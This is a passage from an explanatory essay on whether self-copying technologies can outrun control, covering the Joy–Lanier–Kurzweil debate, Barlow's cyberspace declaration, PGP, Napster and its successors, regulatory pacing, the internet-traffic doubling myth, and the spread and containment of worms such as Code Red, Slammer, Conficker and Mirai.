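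Brown and Duguid thought computer networks had an extra advantage. The connections that carry a virus also carry warnings and cures, and they help investigators trace the source. This is true, but the cure has to start later. Suppose a virus doubles every day and a cure, released three days after it, passes from user to user at the same speed. The cure will then have reached only an eighth as many machines as the virus, and that ratio stays the same for as long as both keep doubling. To catch up, it has to spread faster. If T is the doubling time of the virus, T_c that of the cure and D the delay, the cure draws level after

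t = D × T / (T − T_c)

A cure that doubles every half day would take six days from the start of the outbreak, and by then the virus would have multiplied 64-fold. A company can do better by sending a repair to every machine from a central server, if people install it.

Two of their other reassurances are weaker. One is that a virus that is too efficient would kill its hosts and have nowhere left to reproduce. They compare this to a nuclear reaction that runs too fast and destroys its fuel in a single explosion. This limits how long the virus lasts, but an engineered plague could still kill a large part of the population before it died out.

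The other argument is that laboratories watch one another and that competition between them helps prevent leaks. Competition gives a firm a reason to guard its secrets, but also to hide an accident from its rivals and the public.

### Faster computers and bad software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked Joy's reliance on Moore's law. He agreed that hardware was improving exponentially and, like Joy, thought computers could be a million times faster in about 30 years. But an intelligent robot also needs software, and he saw no sign that software was improving nearly as fast.

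His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took about an hour. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop, but the program had to run overnight. He had far more files, and his disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection that moved data on and off it, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for data.

Some tasks get harder even without a bottleneck of this kind. A program that compares every file with every other does four times as much work when the number of files doubles. If the processor has also doubled in speed, the job still takes twice as long. After ten doublings of both, it takes about a thousand times as long.

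Lanier blamed "brittleness" for much of the rest. Software breaks before it bends, so a small error can stop a whole system, and programmers have to keep adding to old code that nobody dares to replace. He told MetroActive that he had spent much of his twenties trying and failing to make software without brittleness.

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a neural network (a program that learns from examples) might solve the problem by itself, by growing large and fast enough to rewrite the operating system it runs on. Lanier replied that, in every case he knew, the part of a system that can change fast can't change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He therefore expected nanomachines to run old software, evolve as slowly as natural organisms do, or depend on people for anything new, and he concluded that bad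 software was people's best protection.

The historian George Dyson thought he had this backwards. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes Dyson's reply that "lousy code" was bringing the digital world to life. Dyson cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had written about building reliable organisms from unreliable parts.

*A truly interesting discussion at Edge.org* (Deneen, 2000) reproduces part of Lanier's reply to his critics. Lanier argued that when an organism dies, others eat it and some of its information survives, whereas nothing more happens after a computer crashes until somebody restarts it. He thought that everything that looks alive about computers comes from the people who maintain them. His argument is similar to Brown and Duguid's point about replicators, with human maintenance as the surroundings that software depends on.

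Bad software may stop people from building very clever machines, but it also leaves security flaws that a very simple program can exploit. A computer virus can spread without evolving or understanding anything, as long as enough machines share the same flaw and their maintainers are slow to fix it.

### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, accepted part of the complaint. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every year. He said that his teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen people had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier, which is roughly consistent with his estimate for software. At those rates, programmers would become 32 times as productive over 30 years, while the same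 money would buy a billion times as much computing power.

He had a better answer on brittleness. Software that lands aircraft or monitors patients is complex and rarely breaks down. More importantly, neural networks and other self-organising methods can grow more complex without becoming as fragile as a program in which people wrote every rule.

Kurzweil also planned to get the software of intelligence by working out how the brain does it. The brain's 100 trillion connections grow from a genome with, by his count, only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. So he thought the brain's basic design could not be hopelessly complicated. He expected hardware able to match a brain to cost $1,000 by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030.

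The sceptics' doubts about intelligent software have proved the least accurate of their doubts a quarter of a century later. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. AI systems now hold long conversations and write working programs. They still don't learn or move about the world as a child does, but they have come much closer to a child's command of language.

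Lanier had qualified his claim. He doubted that Moore's law could overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and researchers did find new ways to design and train neural networks. But those ideas worked so well largely because developers could train very large networks on very large amounts of data. Computing power mattered much more than he had allowed, and the neural network he used as an example of wishful thinking turned out to be the right kind of program to develop.

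Kurzweil was more accurate about the methods than about the route to AI. Developers produced fluent language with neural networks without first building detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions. Lanier's complaint about ordinary software still holds, since people continue to deal with crashes, old code and security holes.

### Which points go on the graph

Lanier and Kurzweil also disagreed about whether the exponential trends were real. After hearing Kurzweil present a long series of graphs in Atlanta, Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Lanier argued that a pessimist could similarly make space exploration appear to be winding down by choosing Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and the then-recent failed missions to Mars.

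Lanier gave the widening of moral concern as another possible example of exponential growth. American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights, women's liberation and animal rights came closer and closer together. Nobody graphed them at the time, but the graph would have looked much like Kurzweil's. To a child of the 1960s, they seemed to be leading to some great culmination around 1969.

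Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more points. Nobody could find a calculating machine from 1901 that gave better value than a computer of 2001. Each type of hardware followed its own S-curve, and when one curve levelled off, engineers moved to the next type. Computing had already gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

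Kurzweil has the stronger argument about computing, because the number of calculations a dollar buys can be measured, and a sceptic can add machines that he left out. His other graphs are much easier to doubt. One runs from events such as the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals first appeared, to modern technology. Someone has to decide which events count as milestones, and people remember many more from recent times than from the distant past, which by itself makes history seem to speed up.

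Growth through a chain of S-curves can also stop. When one kind of hardware reaches its limit, engineers have a strong reason to look for a successor, but they may not find one in time. Four successful changes are good evidence that a fifth will come, but not much evidence about a tenth.

A trend can also continue without having the effect people expect. Lanier recalled that in 1966 Time magazine expected that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work, and everyone would receive a comfortable income by post. Productivity kept rising exponentially, as the magazine had assumed, but people still worked. His suggested reasons included population growth, unequal wealth and a work ethic built into law and habit. This example may be his best support for Brown and Duguid, because the social part of the forecast failed even though the technological part came true.

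He concluded that such trends are real but local, and end when something interrupts them or they run "out of world to expand into". He admitted that the hard part is telling when a process will outgrow its surroundings for a while, as the internet had outgrown both the population and the economy. This case matters most for Joy's argument, because a replicator that must eventually stop can still do a great deal of damage first.

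### When the surroundings are not enough

Brown and Duguid's claim about surroundings still holds despite their mistake about AI, because even a very intelligent replicator needs somewhere to run. But a replicator that adapts can get round the changes people make to its surroundings. Brown and Duguid quote Ralph Merkle, who had designed nanomachines on a computer, on how hard it is to make a machine copy itself even in a controlled environment. Giving it the "marvelous adaptability" of living things would be much harder still. This difficulty is another reason to worry less about nanomachines than about organisms, but it would be less reassuring about an AI program that could look for a different way into each computer.

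Lanier's germs show how little adaptation is needed, since a germ can become dangerous just by no longer responding to the drug. In the earlier example, hand washing and fewer contacts brought R down from 3 to 0.75. If a new strain spreads so easily that hand washing no longer makes a difference, R goes back up to 1.5. An outbreak that was shrinking by a quarter in each generation then grows by half in each generation, even though people are still taking the same precautions.

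The argument can fail without any adaptation if the response is slow. Brown and Duguid took heart from how Americans responded to industrial growth and mass migration around 1900, by passing antitrust laws and founding organisations such as the American Red Cross and the NAACP. That response was impressive, but it took decades. Brown and Duguid also wrote that delay and caution can be useful when speed is part of the problem. That is true when an institution delays a dangerous technology, but not when it delays the countermeasure.

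It matters a great deal whether a limit is there from the start. A replicator that needs a purified chemical found only in a laboratory stops copying itself as soon as it escapes, even if nobody notices. Kurzweil's preferred safeguard, in which each machine has to fetch its instructions from a central server, deliberately creates a similar dependence. Quarantines and repairs, however, begin only after somebody has recognised the problem, and the replicator keeps multiplying in the meantime.

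People may also depend on the same surroundings as the replicator. Brown and Duguid acknowledged this for living things. DDT worked against the mosquitoes that carry malaria but did lasting damage to other species, and doctors find it hard to make a patient's body hostile to cancer without harming the patient. They were more confident about computers, because users can always disconnect from the network or shut down. But a hospital that disconnects to keep out a computer virus may also lose access to its patients' records, so its managers have a strong reason to wait until they are sure the threat is real.

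## Claims that the internet would spread too fast to govern

Almost nobody wanted the kind of growth that Joy and his critics were arguing about, but many early internet users expected the network to grow beyond control and were delighted by the prospect.

In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, who had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. The manifesto told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty over people online and no means of enforcement those people had reason to fear (Barlow, 1996). President Clinton had just signed a telecommunications law that, by Barlow's account, threatened people with a $250,000 fine for swearing online.

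In "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" (1996), John Perry Barlow wrote that seven countries, including China and the United States, were trying to "ward off the virus of liberty" with guard posts at the frontiers of cyberspace. He thought these might keep out "the contagion" for a while, but would fail once digital media covered the world. When he emailed the text, he asked people to pass it on and hoped it would go on "changing and growing and self-replicating". Thousands of websites soon had copies.

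Barlow expected control to fail for two main reasons: people can copy anything digital endlessly at no cost, and the police can't use force on someone who has no body. The first reason has held up well, but the second was never true, because everyone online also has a body and usually a home address and a bank account. Barlow conceded that governments would go on ruling people's bodies. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main restrictions on indecent online speech in the law that had provoked him. He had expected the internet to defeat those restrictions without help from any branch of government.

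### Encryption and the export rules

Encryption was a better example for Barlow's side. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people encrypt their email so strongly that, as far as anyone outside the intelligence agencies knew, no government could read it. He hurried because a Senate bill called for communications systems to stay open to government wiretaps. Friends put PGP on bulletin boards and the internet, and people in other countries soon had it.

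American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. Customs investigators spent about three years on Zimmermann's case and dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. Convicting him would not have removed the copies already in circulation. The export rules also did not cover books, so PGP's developers printed the source code of a later version, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

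The rules worked much better on companies. Netscape and Microsoft had sales to lose, so they shipped weakened products abroad. The export version of a web browser typically used a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. The American version used 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so that is

2^(128 − 40) = 2^88 ≈ 3 × 10^26

times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with spare time on about 120 computers. For years, most people outside the United States who used ordinary commercial software got this weak encryption, even though strong encryption was a free download.

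In January 2000 the US government let companies export consumer products with encryption keys of any length after a technical review. PGP had helped make the old rules look pointless. But American firms were also complaining about foreign competitors, online shops needed secure payments, and civil liberties groups were challenging the rules in court. It's hard to say how much of the change came from the copying of PGP.

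PGP's history shows why it helps to distinguish proliferation, the spread of the ability to possess and run a technology, from diffusion, the spread of its use. PGP proliferated almost at once, but few people used it. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with it, and most failed. Encrypted messages became normal only when companies made them automatic, as WhatsApp did for about a billion users in 2016.

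### Napster and its successors

Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers and gained tens of millions of users in less than two years. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), all of whom worked at Microsoft, explained how Napster worked and why it was easy to shut down. They used "darknet" to mean every network and method people use to share digital content, from file-sharing programs to copied discs.

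Earlier music sites had stored songs on central servers, and most disappeared after copyright holders sent legal threats. Napster left the songs on users' own machines and kept only a searchable index of who had what. Every new user brought more songs, which attracted more users. But the index was a central service run by a company in California, and shutting it down could stop the growth.

Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. Courts first made it block searches for particular material, such as songs by Metallica, and then made it police the whole network. By July 2001 Napster said its filter was more than 99 percent effective, but the judge wanted 100 percent, and the service never reopened in its original form. Biddle and colleagues noted that the number of users had fallen as the index shrank, so the feedback that built Napster also worked in reverse.

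Programmers had already removed the weak point with Gnutella, which has no central index. Each computer needs the address of only one or a few others, and the computers pass a search from neighbour to neighbour. Nullsoft, a subsidiary of America Online, published the program in March 2000. America Online withdrew it within about a day, but by then enough people had copies for others to work out the protocol and write their own versions.

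Biddle and colleagues thought the copying would continue whatever happened to any one network. They assumed that some buyers of any popular work would be able to copy it, that people would copy what interested them, and that fast connections would link them. Suppose a film has a million buyers and only one in 100,000 can break its copy protection. The chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995 percent

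and one unprotected copy can supply everyone else. This had already happened with DVDs. The code that broke their protection spread on websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such tools.

Freedom to Tinker (2002), a blog about technology policy, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and summed up the paper as saying that nobody could stop file sharing while people wanted to share. The paper was a little more careful. It argued that even excellent protection is useless if copies spread instantly, but that poor protection works well if people share only within small, isolated groups. Most real networks fall between these extremes, so anything that slows the spread still helps the seller.

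Gnutella was also less decentralised than it looked. Most users downloaded songs without offering any, so a small minority of computers supplied most of the music. Many of these computers had fast connections at universities and companies, and one such connection could carry as much data as about a thousand home modems. The computers' owners were not anonymous, so lawyers had only a small number of people to threaten.

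From 2003 the record companies sued tens of thousands of people, a tiny share of those sharing music. Suing the companies behind the software had more effect. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster because the company had encouraged its users to break the law. The ruling depended on the company's intent, so designing the program without a central index was no defence. A court shut down LimeWire, another popular program, in 2010. Others kept sharing files with BitTorrent, and still do.

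Better legal services probably reduced music piracy the most. Biddle and his co-authors had advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost, because copy protection makes the legal product worse than the pirated one. Apple's music store and later Spotify did roughly that. This took a long time to work, though, and American revenue from recorded music roughly halved between 1999 and the mid-2010s before it recovered.

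### The pacing problem

Many lawyers hold a more sober version of Barlow's view, which they call the pacing problem. Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, wrote in a book quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." He had first published the idea in 1998 and expected conflicts as the gap widened.

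The Clinton White House made a similar argument in its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, warning that attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". It concluded from this that governments should hold back, whereas Barlow had treated speed as a reason to defy them.

Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2008), Downes gave a good explanation for the slowness, which is that people designed law to change slowly. Judges apply old precedents to new facts, and legislatures deliberate to avoid acting on passion or overreacting. That works well while society is also changing slowly. If he is right, the long response time that the argument for fear relies on is deliberate, and shortening it means giving up some of the care that makes laws worth having. Legislators who hurry also run into the Collingridge dilemma, because they have to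 act before they know what the technology will do.

Regulatory delays can be long. The European Commission proposed its General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012, and the rules began to apply in May 2018. Anything that doubled every year would have grown about 80-fold in that time.

Downes's own example is less convincing. In 2008 an American court found eBay not liable for fake Tiffany jewellery sold on its site, while a French court found it liable for fake LVMH goods on nearly identical facts. But both courts applied existing law to a fairly new kind of business. They disagreed about who should pay for policing a marketplace, and they might have disagreed just as much if the technology had not been changing.

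A larger difficulty is that "exponentially" and "incrementally" don't measure the same thing. People can count transistors or users, but there is no unit of law, and one statute can cover a billion users as easily as a thousand. Enforcement is what has to keep up. If a service doubles its users every year, it goes from a million to about a billion in ten years. A regulator who had to deal with each user would have 1,024 times as much work. One who deals with the five companies that run the service still has five companies to deal with. (They will have better lawyers by then.)

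Fast growth can even make this easier, because people want to be where the other users are. They tend to gather on a few large services, as they did on Napster, and those services may give regulators the chokepoint they need.

This reply has limits. A rule aimed at one design can fail against the next, as when the Napster injunction did nothing about Gnutella. Officials may also hesitate to act against a company that has become very large and useful. Curry (2021) argued in *We should beware "the lure of the exponential"* that fast-growing technologies start to cause side effects that slow them down, and that "regulation catches up", citing the new debate about technology monopolies as evidence. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, but the company was 26 years old by then. Regulation can catch up too late to help competitors that have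 already gone out of business.

The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield thinks law can keep up with technology, because law is a tool for governing how people behave as their technology changes. But he expects the gap between the two to keep growing unless people start overhauling the law now.

### Doubling every 100 days

Much of the talk about the internet's speed relied on a number that was wrong. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* announced that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest network operators. Later that year Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic was only about doubling each year. Both worked at AT&T's research laboratory. Over one year the two claims give

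2^(365/100) ≈ 12.6

and

2^(365/365) = 2

After three years the first has reached nearly 2,000-fold and the second 8-fold.

Network operators kept their figures secret, so Coffman and Odlyzko estimated American traffic in several ways. About 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month at an average of 5,000 bits a second, would generate around 1,000 terabytes a month, and offices probably added at least as much. The public exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that this was 30 percent of all traffic, which put the total at about 4,000 terabytes. Figures from the operator MCI implied a total between 2,500 and 3,700 terabytes.

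These numbers are rough but good enough to test the claim. The same method gave 1,800 terabytes a month for the middle of 1996. If traffic had doubled every 100 days from then on, it would have reached about 80,000 terabytes a month by the end of 1997, roughly twenty times the estimate for that date.

Readers could have doubted the 12.6-fold growth in traffic from the Commerce Department's report alone. Its table shows that the number of computers connected to the internet grew by 52 percent between July 1996 and July 1997. Each computer would therefore have had to handle about eight times as much traffic as a year earlier, even though most homes still used slow modems.

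The number had some basis in fact. Traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, or a doubling every 110 days. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the later claim through a paper from the software company Inktomi to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. The Inktomi paper used no data from after 1996. So people kept repeating the doubling time from a two-year spurt after the spurt had ended.

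Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Even with 500 million users worldwide, each would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems that could receive at most 28,000. He thought the myth that traffic was doubling this fast had helped to inflate the bubble in telecommunications shares. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in *Growth of the Internet* that the crash came in 2000, when investors realised that companies had built, or were building, far more capacity than anyone was using.

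The difference also matters for regulation. While a legislature spends two years on a law, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 158-fold. Traffic that doubles annually grows fourfold in that time, which is fast but still possible to plan for.

Traffic is a poor measure of how much there is to regulate. Someone who switches from email to video can use a thousand times as much data without breaking any laws. Odlyzko found that, apart from the web and browsers, new products and services on the internet still took about a decade to reach most of their potential users. That gives regulators much more time than they would expect from the traffic figures.

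### Control through intermediaries

By the mid-2000s Barlow's forecast looked poor. In *Who Controls the Internet?*, the law professors Goldsmith and Wu (2006) described the previous decade as one in which governments kept reasserting themselves. They thought most predictions about the internet had left out government coercion, which "remains far more important than anyone expected" (quoted in Ross). Movius (2007) explains in her review that governments exercise this coercion largely by controlling local intermediaries.

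In 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were, but experts told the court that the company could locate about 70 percent of French visitors from their IP addresses alone. Yahoo had a subsidiary in France, with money and staff that a French court could reach, and in early 2001 it dropped the auctions altogether.

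A government doesn't need to catch everyone for this to work. *Tangled Web*, another review of the book, lists internet providers, search engines, card companies and banks as businesses that national law can reach, and notes that even erratic enforcement can make breaking the law unprofitable for them. Suppose a card company makes $1 million a year from payments to illegal sites and faces a $20 million fine if the authorities catch it. If they catch it one year in ten, the fines average $2 million a year, so the company is better off stopping.

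Moving computers out of governments' reach did little to help people escape regulation. One company set up a "data haven" on an abandoned wartime platform in the North Sea, but it attracted few customers, and governments could still reach those customers and their banks on land.

China went furthest, filtering traffic at its border and putting legal pressure on companies inside the country. Barlow had expected such barriers to work only briefly. Thirty years later, they still keep most Chinese users away from many foreign sites, although determined people get around them.

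Goldsmith and Wu mostly welcomed the return of national control, writing that "decentralized rule by nation-states reflects what most people want" (quoted in Waldmeir, *The Internet Meets Its Match*). That is easier to believe about French voters than about people in China, who have never had a free vote on the matter. Mueller's *The New Cyber-Conservatism* (2006) accused them of "premature triumphalism". Zittrain had already warned that making the internet fit national borders would solve the old legal problems by removing much of what people had valued about a global network.

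Some online activity did stay out of governments' control. Barlow was still defending his Declaration in Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016), and copyright was perhaps his strongest example. Courts closed Napster and LimeWire, but almost any popular song or film can still be found illegally. Spam and fraud persist too, partly because the people behind them often live where the victims' police can't reach them and have no business in the victims' country to lose.

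Strong encryption also remains free to download, but governments can still put pressure on the companies that make it easy to use. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for online backups to new users in Britain, after the British government demanded access. People in Britain could still encrypt files, but they now had to find a program and learn to use it, which most people won't do.

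Control through intermediaries is often enough for piracy, because a record company can tolerate a few determined copiers if most people pay. It is not enough when a few users can do great harm, which is the worry about open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep. Intermediaries also offer little protection against a worm, which copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone requesting it.

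## What computer worms showed about fast spread

Computer worms are the best-measured case of a self-copying technology spreading uncontrolled. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, distinguish worms from viruses, which rely on people to spread them. Most worms look for new machines by trying internet addresses at random, so some of their probes go to unused addresses. Researchers can estimate how many machines a worm has reached by monitoring one block of these addresses.

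The early worms were meant to be useful. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, wrote five worms that did jobs such as posting announcements. Researchers dropped the idea after realising how much damage a malfunction could do.

### Why random search produces an S-curve

The internet of that period had about 4.3 billion possible addresses (2^32). Suppose 430,000 of them belong to machines with the same flaw, and each copy of a worm tries ten addresses a second. One try in 10,000 reaches a vulnerable machine, so each copy infects another about every 17 minutes. New copies start searching at once, so the total grows exponentially. When the worm is on half of the vulnerable machines, half of those a copy finds are already infected, and it needs about 33 minutes to infect a new one. Near the end, almost all the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected.

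Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this with the logistic equation, using K for the growth rate at the start, meaning the number of machines one copy can infect per hour. If each copy tries s addresses an hour and N machines are vulnerable, then

K = s × N / 2^32

so a worm spreads faster when more machines share the flaw.

"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" (2002) fits a logistic growth equation to traffic from Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001. The equation's growth rate, K, is the number of vulnerable servers that each infected server could find and infect per hour early in the outbreak. K was about 1.8 on 19 July, but only 0.7 when the worm returned on 1 August. The worm's program had not changed, so the paper attributes the drop to a fall of about 60 percent in the number of vulnerable machines.

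That was probably too optimistic. Moore and his co-authors checked a random 10,000 of the infected machines each day, and only about 32 percent had the patch (the repair from Microsoft) when the worm returned. Their count of infected addresses on the first day fell from 359,000 in the first outbreak to 275,000 in the second, a drop of 23 percent. The equation describes the shape of an outbreak well but is a poor way to count repairs, because the estimate based on K used traffic at a single site and K would also fall if networks blocked some of the probes.

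Exponential growth also requires a worm's copies to search independently. In Code Red's first version, every copy worked through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already tried. The number of infections grew roughly linearly and stayed small. A week later somebody released a nearly identical version without this mistake, and it infected 359,000 machines.

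### Five outbreaks

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Doubling time | What ended the growth | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 (a rough guess) | Not measured | Administrators disconnected and repaired machines | Little after a few days |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 in under 14 hours | 37 minutes as reported, probably nearer 26 | Few targets left, then a built-in stop | Monthly returns into 2002 |
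| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds as reported, probably nearer 6 | Saturated links and few targets left | Stray copies for years |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Several million | No reliable figure | Patches, while defenders took over its control addresses | About a million machines six years later |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | About 75 minutes, briefly | Few targets left, then repairs by network operators | About 100,000 devices in February 2017 |

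Robert T. Morris, a graduate student, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the evening of 2 November 1988. It copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a standstill, so people noticed it within hours. The usual estimate that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, began as a guess. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and shared fixes, and most sites were working again within days.

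Code Red spread much further. At its peak it was infecting more than 2,000 machines a minute, mostly in homes and small businesses. The number of active copies rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, which suggests many were on office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to, but it was already running out of targets. Machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it until the next month, when it started again everywhere. Staniford and colleagues found that it was still returning each month, stronger each time, for reasons they couldn't explain.

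Slammer reached fewer machines but spread far faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, early on a Saturday morning in January 2003. After about three minutes, its copies were sending 55 million probes a second, and its growth slowed because many networks could not carry more traffic.

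Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows computers in homes, hospitals and government offices. Estimates of the number infected range from several million to more than ten million. The infected computers formed a botnet, a group of machines that someone controls remotely, but whoever ran the botnet made surprisingly little use of it.

Mirai also formed a botnet, though from home routers, security cameras and video recorders. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). It settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. It jumped to 600,000 in late November, after somebody added a second way to infect devices, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

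All of these counts are rough. Over two weeks in August 2001, two million addresses sent Code Red probes, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Internet providers often give a customer a new address, so one infected machine can be counted many times. A whole office can also share one address and be counted as one machine.

### Doubling times that need correcting

The famous figure of 8.5 seconds for Slammer seems to be a small mistake. It comes from a preliminary report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, which estimated that each copy could infect seven machines a minute. Dividing 60 seconds by seven gives 8.6, the average time a copy takes to infect one other machine. But the new copies are infecting machines as well, so the total doubles sooner:

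T = 0.693 / K = 0.693 / 7 minutes ≈ 6 seconds

The 37-minute doubling time reported for Code Red probably has the same origin. Moore, Shannon and Brown drew a curve through their data using K = 1.6 per hour, which means that each copy makes one new infection every 37.5 minutes and the number of copies doubles every 26 minutes. In Slammer's first minute, one copy would become about 130 if the number doubled every 8.5 seconds, or about 1,100 if each copy made seven infections a minute, and both rates are too fast for anyone to have responded in time.

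Mirai's doubling time of 76 minutes can only describe a short stretch of its growth. The botnet had 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. If it had doubled every 76 minutes in between, it would have passed 500 million. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several reasons for the modest growth, including weak devices and slow connections. Another is that infected devices only reported new targets, and a separate program run by the attackers installed the malware. Mirai was therefore less self-sufficient than Code Red, and its growth may have depended on how fast that program could work.

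### A forecast of worms too fast for people

In a paper from the summer of 2002, when Code Red was the obvious example of a fast worm, Staniford and colleagues argued that a better-designed one could infect most vulnerable machines in between a few minutes and an hour. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. A "flash worm" might need only tens of seconds. At the time, experts identified new worms by discussing them on mailing lists, which took hours at best.

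Slammer proved them right about five months later. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, even though it was a Saturday morning. The traffic was also easy to block, because it was easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed for anything important. But Moore and colleagues concluded that the blocking did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. To hold Slammer to about 1,000 machines, defenders would have had to stop it within ten doublings, or roughly a minute.

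In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), quoted in *The math behind Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time a flash worm would need to spread. In their simulation, one reached 95 percent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

No worm is known to have come close to that on the real internet, and very fast worms became less common after 2004, partly because there were fewer easy targets. That year Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default, more home computers sat behind routers that blocked unexpected traffic, and automatic updates became normal. Criminals had also learned that an infected machine is worth more if its owner doesn't notice. Conficker's size was closer to another of the 2002 forecasts, that a slow worm hidden in ordinary traffic might take over ten million machines, although Conficker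 was neither slow nor well hidden.

Staniford and colleagues had also proposed a "Center for Disease Control" for the internet. It would run sensors across the network, keep experts on call to analyse new worms, and send machines instructions for blocking them automatically. They recognised that this raised awkward questions, such as who would control the blocking and who would pay when it cut off legitimate traffic. Nobody built a centre on the scale they proposed. Defenders mostly compensated for slow human response by making fewer machines vulnerable.

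### How the growth ended

Slammer and Code Red slowed mainly because they ran out of machines to infect. This is a very weak form of control, since by then a worm has done most of its spreading. Slammer's copies also slowed the worm by competing for bandwidth on crowded links, but the crowding cut off its victims and many of their neighbours.

Patches could have prevented far more infections. Microsoft had released one for Code Red's flaw 23 days before the large outbreak, one for Slammer's about six months before, and one for Conficker's about a month before. In these cases people knew about the danger before the growth began, which is earlier than the argument for fear assumes, but the patches were not installed quickly enough.

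Even an outbreak did not always speed up patching. In the last week of July 2001, when Code Red was widely reported and due to return on 1 August, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percent a day. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent. By mid-August, the share was about 66 percent in Britain and 13 percent in China. Moore and colleagues thought warnings needed to reach non-English-speaking countries better, and concluded that patching alone would not contain worms.

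Defenders contained Conficker partly by making it hard for its operators to send it commands. Infected machines looked for instructions at web addresses that changed daily, and the worm's later versions could generate 50,000 a day. Microsoft, other companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked most of them. This made the network of infected machines much harder to use but did not remove the worm from them.

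The same approach would have been harder with Mirai. Its creators published the source code at the end of September 2016, and other people set up their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, so taking over one group would have left 32. Arresting the creators could not take the code out of circulation either, and criminals were still building botnets from it in 2025.

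Network operators had more success. The number of infected devices on Telefónica's Colombian network fell by 98.5 percent between September and February, and that network and two others accounted for about 30 percent of the total decline. Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers soon after the November attack. Operators acted too slowly to stop Mirai from growing, but they could reach many devices whose owners would never have repaired them.

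The clean-up was still incomplete. The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) reports 34,062 addresses with signs of Mirai from July to September 2017, against 184,258 over the twelve months to July. The fall looks larger than it was because a longer period picks up more addresses. Some experts also doubted that owners had made their devices any safer.

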